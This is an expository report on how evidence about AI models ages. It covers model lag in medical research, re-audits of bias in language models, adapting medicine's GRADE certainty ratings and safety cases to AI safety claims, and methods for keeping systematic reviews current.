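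The "kind of capability" item requires authors to say whether their result is about the best AI available, the AI people commonly use, or one class of model. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, would fail this item if it claimed to show what the best AI can do.

The three essential items take about two sentences to report, and Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that lack them without peer review. But the checklist's separate specification gives different grounds for rejection, a missing version or a missing test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date should be one of the essential items, because missing test dates are the reason their own headline figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

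### The widening lag in medicine

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the age of the models studied instead of their capability. They collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, an index of medical research. They could calculate the lag for 5,775 of these, measured as the number of quarters between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026.

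Some of that rise was automatic. Once a developer stops updating a model family, its newest member gets one quarter older every quarter, so the average lag grows even if researchers don't change their habits. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so researchers' moves to newer models offset about 56% of the expected growth (1 − 0.329/0.753).

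Randomised trials, usually the most trusted design in medicine, tested models that were 4.6 quarters older than those in the comparison group of other empirical studies. A second statistical method gave a difference of 1.6 quarters, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only half of the trials specified the model version, compared with 83% of studies that compared models directly.

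Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of the models they test, not because they take longer. They point out that 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

Slow research could still explain much of this difference. The method would count a trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and was published in 2026 as having chosen a discontinued family, even though the family was current when the trial began. When a study names only "GPT-4", the method assumes the study used the newest GPT-4 release at the time of publication. A slow trial and a quick preprint would then get the same lag even if the trial had used a much older release. The comparison of current families also includes only 22 trials.

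Their practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on who is right, is to treat the model as a replaceable part of the trial, so that doctors in a two-year study get the newest version as it arrives. The trial would test a way of working with AI instead of one discontinued product, although the researchers would have to record which version the doctors used for each patient.

### Forty papers in detail

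Iacono's audit is far smaller, covering 40 papers from the year to 17 July 2026 (25 journal articles, 14 preprints and a laboratory report). The newest model in each paper was a median of 281 days old at publication, ranging from 11 to 939 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old, so a recent posting date doesn't guarantee recent evidence.

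In 35 of the 40 papers, at least one of the model families tested already had a newer model by the time of publication. Seven papers identified a model precisely, for example by a dated version. Only three papers clearly reran part of their work on a successor, and a fourth added a newer model late but didn't present it as an update.

Iacono picked the papers by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so the figures can't be generalised beyond these 40. Iacono didn't use a fixed search, and nobody else checked the coding. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, helped find the candidates, and every paper in the set tested an OpenAI system, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched. The ages could also be too low, because a paper counts as recent if it tested one new model alongside several old ones.

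The more useful part of the paper is probably its table of claim types, adapted here:

| Type of claim | Examples | How it tends to age | What authors should do at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI cannot do this" | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the test set-up | Give full model details and dates, note newer models at acceptance, and retest some cases if the conclusion could change |
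| Behaviour of a product in use | Refusals, routing, tool use, speed, cost | Fast, when the product or its policies change | Report the whole set-up and name the changes that would require a review |
| Error patterns and their causes | Types of failure, effects of wording, overconfidence | Varies; a pattern can outlast a score | Retest typical failures and say which cause should carry over |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption, working habits | Often slowly, though the model still matters | Keep the model details and consider whether the effect depends on them |

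Iacono offers the table as an aid to reporting and doesn't estimate a decay rate, despite the "half-lives" in the paper's title. Nobody has yet tested whether different readers would sort claims into the same rows, or whether claims in the "fast" rows go out of date faster.

Six reporting practices go with it:

1. State which type of claim the paper makes, since that determines how much updating it needs.
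2. Publish the "Model Facts", including the exact version, test dates, settings, tools and means of access.
3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and say which conclusions they might affect.
4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose a few test cases in advance and run them on the next model. Iacono calls this a sentinel bridge.
5. Leave the original analysis as it was and publish updates as dated additions, including those that weaken the conclusion.
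6. Name the events that would prompt a new test, and write results in the past tense with their dates.

The sentinel bridge takes the least work of any way to check whether a claim is out of date, but a small one reliably detects only large changes. Suppose Tern Labs reruns 20 randomly chosen programs on its next model and plans to repeat the whole test if the model exploits seven or more. If the true success rate is still 15%, the chance of repeating the test unnecessarily is about 2%. The chance of detecting a rise is 75% if the rate is now 40%, but only 21% if it is now 25%. Iacono recommends choosing difficult, borderline and safety-critical cases, which should work better than a random sample.

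### Would one expiry date work for all evidence?

A simple rule would be to distrust any AI result more than a year old. New York City has a similar rule for AI tools used in hiring. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit of these tools, and each audit is valid for up to a year.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a bias audit stays accurate over time. Language models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, a year later, and again five weeks after that, sending 248,400 requests in total.

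Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Given exactly the same prompts, it showed a different overall pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over white American names, previously 0.30 standard deviations, disappeared. The overall change was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but no individual change was significant under the stricter of two methods. The repeat five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the second round.

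The direction of the main bias was much more stable. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs, across models from five companies. But the size of the bias changed, and sometimes its form did too. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the others it funded. With its successor, that difference fell to about €9,000, but the model funded elite founders much more often. An auditor who relied on the old report would have looked for the bias in the amounts given rather than in the decisions about whom to fund.

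A one-year limit would therefore have been too long for the finding about French names and shorter than necessary for the finding that models favour elite universities. It might also be too long for findings about Claude Fable 5.1, whose preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model's name did not change.

The study has limits. Only GPT-4.1 could be compared directly over the full year, and in 2025 nobody recorded which model the service reported using. Facchini developed the theory behind the study after seeing the results of the first two rounds. Investment decisions are also not closely related to the dangers that a system card covers.

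A smooth decay curve has the same problem as a fixed date. The Tern 4 result might have lost nearly all its value as reassurance on the day users got the debugger, but a curve that halves the value of evidence every twelve months would still put it at 63% in November (0.5^(8/12)). *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses such a curve as a rough illustration but acknowledges that evidence about AI often loses value in sudden drops, and at different rates for different systems.

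Facchini recommends new audits whenever a model changes rather than at fixed intervals, but outsiders often can't tell when a model has changed. The study found that providers replace and retire models at their own discretion, with zero to six months' notice, so an auditor who waits for an announcement may wait too long. A maximum age for audits is crude, but it doesn't require the provider's cooperation, so it makes sense as a backstop for unannounced changes.

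### Which safety claims age fast, and which slowly?

Claims that a model cannot do something usually go out of date fastest, since a new model, a better prompt or an extra tool can overturn them. Iacono cites OpenAI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5. Part of that rise may come from differences in how OpenAI ran the tests, but an estimate of AI's limits based on GPT-4o's score would still soon have been far too low.

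A model's test scores can change within months, even if its general name stays the same. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% in the three months from March 2023, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

Rankings also go out of date quickly, and sometimes a benchmark stops distinguishing the best models before those models are outdated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated in this way, older ones more often than newer ones.

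Claims about refusals and safeguards depend on choices a developer can quickly reverse. A finding that Fable 5 passes blocked biology questions to Opus 4.8 became outdated when Anthropic switched them to Opus 5. The direction of a safety finding may also reverse in newer models. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models leave important information out of medical answers. One of its measures was +0.82 for GPT-4o, −0.52 for GPT-5.2 and −1.27 for GPT-5.4. These tests were small and exploratory, GPT-4o had only a single run, and a sixth of GPT-5.2's answers were blank, so the results show only that such a reversal is possible.

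Evidence that a model can do something dangerous lasts longer, especially if anyone can download the model. A developer can add a filter to its own service but can't recall copies that people already have. If testers show that a downloadable model can write working attack code, that will still be true of those copies in five years, although better defences may have made the code harmless by then.

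Some kinds of failure also persist across model generations. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examined an AI-written autobiography from 2025 that contained invented events. When the test was repeated with two models from 2026 and the same source material, the text for every one of the 60 sampled days still failed a fact check. Pass-or-fail scoring could hide some improvement, since a day with one invention fails just as a day with ten does. But the results clearly still supported the claim that models invent details when they write a life story from thin records.

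Findings about people may stay accurate longest, though they still depend on what the AI can do. If office workers stop checking a model's answers after a week without errors, a better model probably won't make them more careful. The harm from their carelessness will depend on how often the new model is wrong. A decision-maker could reasonably keep the old finding about the workers and ask for the new model's error rate.

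Rerunning an old test can check whether the original result was right or whether it also applies to other models. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) first repeats an earlier experiment in its original set-up on 100 new games and finds the same weakness. Finding out whether other models share the weakness takes a separate test. If Tern Labs tested only its newest model and got 60%, it would not know whether the original 15% had been wrong or the model had improved. It would have to retest the old version to find out, which is possible only if it kept a copy.

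*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that once a model has changed materially, testers need new evidence about its answers but can often reuse the old evaluation's task definitions, answer keys and scoring rules. Tern Labs could keep its 120 programs, repair the script that counted crashes as failures, and run the test on the version its customers use. If a company replaces its models faster than anyone can test them, old results still don't apply to the new models by default, and the planned use may be impractical.

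## How would medicine's grading system rate this evidence?

People who write medical guidelines often have to rely on evidence that is old, thin or about patients unlike those the guideline is for. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating how certain a body of evidence is and deciding how firm the resulting advice should be. According to Guyatt's *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), GRADE's instructions had become outdated and poorly organised after twenty years of papers. In 2025 the medical journal *BMJ* published a shorter version, called Core GRADE, as a seven-part series.

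### How a rating works

Guyatt's *Core GRADE 1* (2025) explains that GRADE users start with a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). For example, they might ask whether steroids, compared with no steroids, reduce deaths among people in hospital with pneumonia. "Do steroids help with pneumonia?" would be too vague. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because a trial may be reliable on deaths, which are hard to miscount, but not on pain, which patients may report differently if they know which treatment they had.

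Under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), users then choose one of two thresholds: no effect at all, or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. In one of the paper's examples, a review found that steroids for pneumonia led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Every value in the interval is a reduction in deaths, so the estimate is precise enough to show that steroids save some lives. But if only a reduction of at least 10 per 1,000 were important to patients, the interval would include effects that are too small, and users would lower the rating.

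Randomised trials start at high certainty. Other studies of treatments start at low, because treated and untreated people may differ in ways nobody measured. Users then lower the rating for any of five problems, usually by one level each but sometimes by two. The final level determines how they word the result:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
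| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

Users can also raise the rating of a sound non-randomised study. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows this when the effect is large or when larger doses have larger effects. Users consider adding one level if a treatment more than doubles or more than halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. GRADEpro's older *GRADE Handbook* also allows a higher rating when the likely hidden differences between the groups would have worked against the result.

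### The five problems in AI testing

Each reason for lowering a rating has a counterpart in AI testing:

| Problem | In medicine | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Assessors know who got the drug | A scoring script counts crashes as failures |
| Inconsistency | Trials of one drug disagree and nobody knows why | Two organisations report different scores for one model on one test |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled adults, but the question is about children | Testers used another version of the model, or made little effort to bring out its ability |
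| Imprecision | Few patients had the outcome | Only five teams took part |
| Publication bias | A company never publishes a failed trial | A developer leaves test runs out of its system card |

Indirectness matters most for old evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mismatch between the question and the studies. One of its examples closely resembles the problem of outdated models. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it poorly, but nobody had run new trials. The guideline panel decided that the old trials, though still correct about the earlier virus, were now very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the drugs.

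Weak elicitation is like patients not taking their pills. In a trial of nortriptyline for people giving up smoking, 11% of the treated group had quit smoking after a year, compared with 9% of the comparison group. But only 59% of the treated group were still taking the drug after four weeks, so the result was indirect evidence about people who use it as intended. Similarly, a test that gives a model one attempt and no debugger is indirect evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model, though it may be direct evidence about casual users.

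A benchmark score is usually a surrogate outcome, an easy measurement that stands in for the thing people care about. Core GRADE users lower the rating of surrogate evidence by one or two levels, depending on how well the surrogate predicts the real outcome. If the real outcome is fractures, they might lower the rating by one level for bone density and two for blood chemistry. A multiple-choice virology test could reasonably lose two levels as evidence about whether a model would help someone cause harm.

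Selective publication can distort a whole field. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US regulator. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive, but 22 of the 36 negative or doubtful ones were unpublished. A developer that ran a safety test and left it out of the system card would create the same problem. If a tester tried several prompts and reported the result for only one, Core GRADE users would count this as risk of bias in that test, not as publication bias.

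Medicine's graders also consider the direction of a bias, and don't lower the rating if the bias would have worked against the conclusion. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able, so a grader should lower the rating of the reassuring claim that a model can't write attack code, but not of the alarming claim that it can.

The starting level is harder to translate, because a benchmark usually tests one model without a comparison group. In medicine, studies without a comparison group normally end up rated as very low certainty, except when they measure harms that only the treatment could have caused. A study of more than 97,000 colonoscopies found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000, which counts as high-certainty evidence because bowels almost never perforate on their own. Similarly, if a model writes working attack code by itself in a sound test, nobody needs a control group to show that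 it can. Showing that the model makes criminals more successful does require a control group, because they might have succeeded without it.

Core GRADE users normally ignore small mismatches between the patients they treat and those studied, such as treating slightly older patients, because the relative effect of a treatment seldom differs much between groups. That assumption doesn't carry over to AI testing, where better tools and instructions can greatly change a model's score, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. People who grade AI evidence should therefore lower ratings for indirectness more readily than doctors do.

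### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

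Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

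Some secondary results favoured the models. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. An analysis planned after the results were known pooled the five tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Its 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. However, on the one task where the researchers checked for a dose effect, people who used the models more did no better.

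### Grading the trial twice

Suppose a panel decides that a change of three successes per 100 novices would matter. Applying the ratio to the internet group's 6.6% success rate gives 1.4 fewer successes per 100, with an interval from 5.0 fewer to 10.7 more. The estimated change is smaller than three, so the panel rates its certainty that the models made little or no difference. It then rates its certainty that the same is true of a new model released in late 2026, again with its safety filters off.

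| Step | Mid-2025 models | A late-2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High, because this was a randomised trial | High, because the evidence is the same trial |
| Risk of bias | No change: allocation was concealed, assessors were blinded, and about as many people dropped out of each group | No change, for the same reasons |
| Inconsistency | No change: there is only one trial | No change |
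| Indirectness | No change: the trial tested these models on these tasks | Down at least one level: a newer model could well have a different effect |
| Imprecision | Down two levels: the interval includes both an important rise and an important fall | Down two levels |
| Publication bias | No change: the researchers registered the trial in advance, and there is no sign of missing trials | No change |
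| Rating up | Does not apply to randomised trials | Does not apply |
| Final certainty | **Low** | **Very low** |

The panel could say that mid-2025 models "may" have made little or no difference to novices' success on the core tasks. It could say only that the evidence about the late-2026 model is very uncertain.

Two of these steps are open to challenge. The participants knew which group they were in, and those without models may have become discouraged. But that would have made the models look more helpful, and the trial found no significant benefit, so this bias is no reason to lower the rating. The judgment on publication bias is less clear. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Core GRADE users are suspicious of small, industry-funded studies. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and a single registered trial gives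 little reason to suspect publication bias.

The case for indirectness rests on more than the models' age. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave participants wrong technical information. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors, so later systems may remove one of the obstacles that held participants back. The researchers also warn against using the trial to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

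With several thousand participants and a narrow interval, a larger trial could have earned a high rating for the mid-2025 models, but the rating for the late-2026 model would still have been moderate at best. The age of the evidence would have mattered less if the trial had found a large benefit. A newer model would probably help at least as much as an older one, so a panel would have less reason to doubt that the danger remained.

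### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE users decide what to recommend in a separate step. According to Guyatt's *Core GRADE 7* (2025), they consider patients' values and preferences, and then cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness. Recommendations are either strong or conditional, and strong ones generally require high or moderate certainty.

There are exceptions, as the covid-19 panel's advice shows. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five kinds of situation in which a strong recommendation may be justified anyway, and describes them as cases where the panel would have little to regret if it turned out to be wrong. One is possible catastrophic harm. A panel could strongly recommend keeping a new model's biology safeguards even if it was very unsure whether the model would help a novice, provided the safeguards caused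 legitimate users little trouble. If they blocked a large share of medical research, the panel would have more to regret.

### Has anyone applied GRADE to AI safety?

Nobody appears to have published a GRADE rating of a claim that an AI model is safe or dangerous. The closest example is *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods that send each request to a suitable model or part of a model. It adapted the five GRADE problems to benchmark evidence. Descriptive findings started at high certainty, while claims that one method outperforms another started at low. All the comparative claims ended at low or very low certainty.

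Other work has similar aims but uses different methods. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) argues that AI verification lacks a framework for classifying the strength of evidence, and proposes separate scales for internal and external validity. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) grades companies' risk policies rather than evidence. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* sets minimum requirements for anyone who says they have used the method, including a definition of certainty consistent with the group's own. An AI review that only labels its evidence "moderate" would not meet these requirements.

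### Objections to using GRADE for AI

Two careful graders can rate the same evidence differently. In 2026, two reviews of sports research applied GRADE with different rules. *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players* did not consider publication bias, and lowered the rating when a comparison had fewer than 800 participants. *Effects of plyometric training on strength, explosive performance, and agility* used a statistical test as one sign of publication bias, and considered lowering the rating when statistical power was below 80%. The usual reply is that graders should publish their rules so readers can see where they differ.

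An AI example suggests that it would help to publish the list of evidence too. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate the engineering of 30 AI agents, and recorded the strength of the evidence separately. When the models saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same rating, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Consistent ratings aren't necessarily correct, but here the choice of documents mattered more than variation in the models' judgement.

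A more technical objection is that AI tests aren't random samples from a population. A confidence interval for Tern 4's 18 successes in 120 is calculated as if someone had drawn the 120 programs at random from all programs with security flaws, but an engineer chose them. Medical trials have a milder version of this problem, since they recruit volunteers. A grader can use the interval to account for chance differences among similar programs, and count the gap between those programs and real software as indirectness. That is the right category for the gap, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

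The four levels can also hide important choices. If the panel in the novice trial had cared only about changes of at least eight successes per 100, the interval would have crossed just one threshold and the rating could have been moderate. At twelve per 100, it would have crossed neither, and the trial would have given high certainty that the models made no important difference. The threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a memo that reports only "low" or "high" leaves it out. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a set of answers from the method's developers, openly says that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. Relying on such judgements also lets a panel adjust a rating until it matches what the panel already believed. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a critic's letter to the *BMJ*, complains that people often use GRADE to lend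 credibility to flawed studies.

If most AI evidence ends up rated low, the rating may not help anyone choose between options, but the reasons for it still can. The rating for the mid-2025 models is low because few novices succeeded, and the remedy is a larger trial or easier tasks. The late-2026 rating is also lowered for indirectness, and the remedy for that is to test the newer model.

Another danger is that officials will treat "low certainty" as a reason to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. GRADE doesn't require such a delay, but its certainty levels don't determine who should bear the burden of proof. A memo could therefore use "we are very uncertain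 whether this model is dangerous" to argue for or against the model's release.

### Safety cases

GRADE rates the evidence for one outcome at a time, but a release decision usually depends on several claims. A safety case sets out those claims, the evidence, and the arguments that connect the two (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Tern Labs might claim that Tern 4 gives attackers little help, with the 15% score as evidence. The argument would need at least three premises: the tested version behaves like the released one, the engineer got as much ability out of the model as an attacker could, and users have no better tools than the tester had.

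A written argument makes staleness easier to find. When Tern Labs gave users a debugger, the premise about tools became false, and anyone with the argument could have seen which conclusion depended on it. A GRADE table from March would not have shown this unless the graders had specified the tools in their question.

Safety cases were developed for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs stay fixed between reviews. Lee and colleagues point out that AI models can reveal new abilities after release, and that a company using another firm's model may not control or even know about updates to it. They propose linking the safety case to ongoing tests so that the case changes with the system.

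It is also hard to say how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If Tern Labs' three premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 73% (0.9³). But the 90% would itself be an opinion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says such estimates are useful for showing a developer which doubts matter most, but warns that outsiders can't easily reproduce them. The developer also usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, so a reviewer has to look for missing premises as well as weak ones.

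### Projectibility

The July 2026 paper *When benchmark inferences do not compose* focuses on the links between pieces of evidence. It calls a step from observed cases to unobserved ones a "projection", and calls the step "projectible" if the evidence justifies it. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed that the same data can fit several general rules. A model that answers every question about a supplied legal text might be good at legal reasoning in general or only at questions that come with the text, and more questions of the same kind won't show which.

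The paper's main principle is that two justified steps don't always add up to a justified chain:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Evidence can justify each of two steps without justifying the inference that combines them. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model knows more virology than experts do, and a separate study shows that experts work faster when they have good advice. Both findings can be right without showing that the model helps novices, because the benchmark didn't measure advice and the study didn't include novices.

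To find such gaps, an auditor compares the end of one step with the start of the next on five points: the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The table compares the novice trial with a decision to release a new model to the public in late 2026.

| Point | The trial | The release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Several mid-2025 models without safety filters | One late-2026 model with its safeguards |
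| Population | Paid novices, mostly undergraduates | Anyone, including people who intend harm |
| Conditions | An equipped laboratory, and no AI for the comparison group | No laboratory provided, and other AI models available to everyone |
| Outcome | Completing three core tasks | Serious harm |
| Period | Eight weeks in summer 2025 | As long as the model is in use |

None of the five matches. GRADE users would record most of these gaps as indirectness and lower the rating once for all of them. The projectibility audit lists them separately and marks each step as supported, defeated or unresolved. This is more useful for planning the next test but less convenient for a minister who wants a single answer. The method is also less proven than GRADE. The paper's main worked example uses hypothetical results, and it doesn't show that two auditors would produce the same record.

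Researchers could close some of the gaps fairly easily by repeating part of the trial with the new model and giving the comparison group the AI models that are already public. No ethical experiment can measure whether completing the tasks would lead to serious harm, so that part of the decision will still depend on expert judgement.

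## How can a body of evidence be kept current?

A medical review that was right when it was finished can be wrong a few years later because new trials have been run. Medical researchers have measured how often this happens and tested several ways to deal with it. Some of these methods work well, but review teams often stop using them once money or interest runs out.

### How fast medical reviews age

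Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures and looked for the first signal that each one needed updating. The signal could be numerical, if new trials changed whether a main result, or any result about deaths, was statistically significant, or changed the size of the effect by at least half, for example from a 20% reduction in risk to a 10% reduction. It could also be new evidence that described the treatment very differently, revealed a harm, or added a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

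The median review lasted 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% already had one at publication. Measured from the last search for trials, only 4% had a signal within one year and 11% within two. Much of the early ageing therefore happened between the search and publication, so readers should judge a review's age by its search date. For the same reason, readers of a system card need to know when the test was run, but public records of AI results often omit that date.

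Reviews whose trials disagreed got signals at about twice the rate of other reviews. If the same is true of AI, a result that two laboratories disagree about needs checking sooner than one they agree on.

### Updating on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to update every review after a fixed time. Cochrane used to recommend two years, but its authors rarely managed it. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 36.7% of 8,141 reviews of treatments had been updated, with a median interval of 57.3 months. The first figure makes updating look a little rarer than it is, since it includes reviews from 2024 that had hardly had time to age. Some of the other reviews may not have needed an update because nobody had run a new trial. But Cochrane reviews don't routinely state whether their authors consider the evidence conclusive, so readers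 can't easily tell whether a review is finished or neglected.

New evidence doesn't clearly make authors update their reviews sooner. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) examined Cochrane reviews from 2010 that had been updated by June 2017. For 15 of them, a relevant trial had come out within a year of the review. Authors searched again after a median of 25.3 months for these reviews, compared with 34.4 months for the others. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and with only 15 reviews in one group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The eight reviews whose conclusions changed took longest, with a median of 48.4 months, during which readers had only the old conclusion. Perhaps the longer wait gave more evidence time to build up.

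Most updates don't change a review's conclusions. Jaidee, Moher and Laopaiboon (2010), in *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, studied 101 updated reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. The updates added trials to 76 of the reviews, which changed the numbers in 54 and the conclusions in two, or one in 38. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, conclusions changed in 8 of 204 updates with a meta-analysis of a main outcome, or about one in 26.

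Those two reviews were also among the quickest to be updated, at 1.1 and 1.6 years, which is the opposite of what Bashir and colleagues found. Neither pattern is reliable, because one study had only two changed conclusions and the other had eight. Updating at short intervals wastes work on the many reviews whose conclusions haven't changed, but waiting longer leaves the few wrong ones in use.

### Watching for signals

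Surveillance is a cheap check of whether a full update is worth doing. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013), in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, describe one that two research centres ran for a US government health agency:

1. Six months after a review comes out, search five general medical journals and about five specialist ones for new studies.
2. Ask the review's authors and outside experts whether each conclusion still holds.
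3. Check safety alerts from regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada.
4. Rate each conclusion on a four-step scale that runs from current to outdated.
5. Give the whole review a low, medium or high priority for updating, and check it again six months later unless the priority is high.

A review can get high priority for updating because of a single outdated conclusion if following it could harm patients. Of the first 24 reviews, 17 got low priority, five medium and two high. Neither the time since the last search nor the number of new studies reliably indicated which reviews had a problem. The researchers decided that checking once a year would be enough.

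Such a system is useful only if its signals predict which conclusions will change. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, could test this because the agency paid for full updates of nine reviews, including two that the researchers had rated low priority. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) compared their 2009 ratings with 127 conclusions in the later updates.

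| Rating in 2009 | Conclusions | Good match with the update | Fair match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 85 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly out of date | 27 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Probably out of date | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of date | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The label "still valid" was almost always right. "Possibly out of date" was often a false alarm, since a fair match in that row means that the conclusion did not change in substance. For safety decisions, a false alarm is better than a missed change, because it wastes a few weeks of work and a missed change can do much more harm. The one poor match was a conclusion that surgery and drugs worked equally well for acid reflux, which the update revised in favour of surgery. One of the studies that led to the revision came out after the surveillance search.

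The predicted priority was right for seven of the nine reviews, a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, nine reviews is a small sample, and the same team made the predictions and judged their accuracy.

### Living reviews

Reviewers keep a living review current by continually searching for new evidence and updating the review under a stated rule. This takes a lot of work, so F1000Research's *How to Publish* repeats Cochrane's three reasons for starting one: the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions.

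Review teams search and update at different intervals. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe a review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. A 2026 plan for a review of Alzheimer's drugs, *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, calls for a search every six months and extra updates after a major regulatory approval or an important new trial. *Interventions for myopia control in children* will add new studies to the published review only when they change a finding or the confidence in it. Frequent searches with infrequent rewrites avoid much of the wasted work in scheduled updates.

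A living review also needs a rule for when to stop. The reporting standard *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* recommends that authors state their rule or say that they have none. Its suggested reasons to stop include that the evidence is conclusive, the topic has become less important, no new studies are expected, or resources are lacking.

Many living reviews stop being updated without any notice. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews on covid-19 had never been updated by June 2023. Six reviews had promised an update every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule. When the researchers compared 16 of the reviews with a separate list of covid-19 trials, they found that the reviews had dealt with 118 relevant trials and were missing another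 119.

The review teams blamed editorial delays, lost funding, fading commitment and the work of screening search results. Some believed their conclusions still held but had no way to tell readers.

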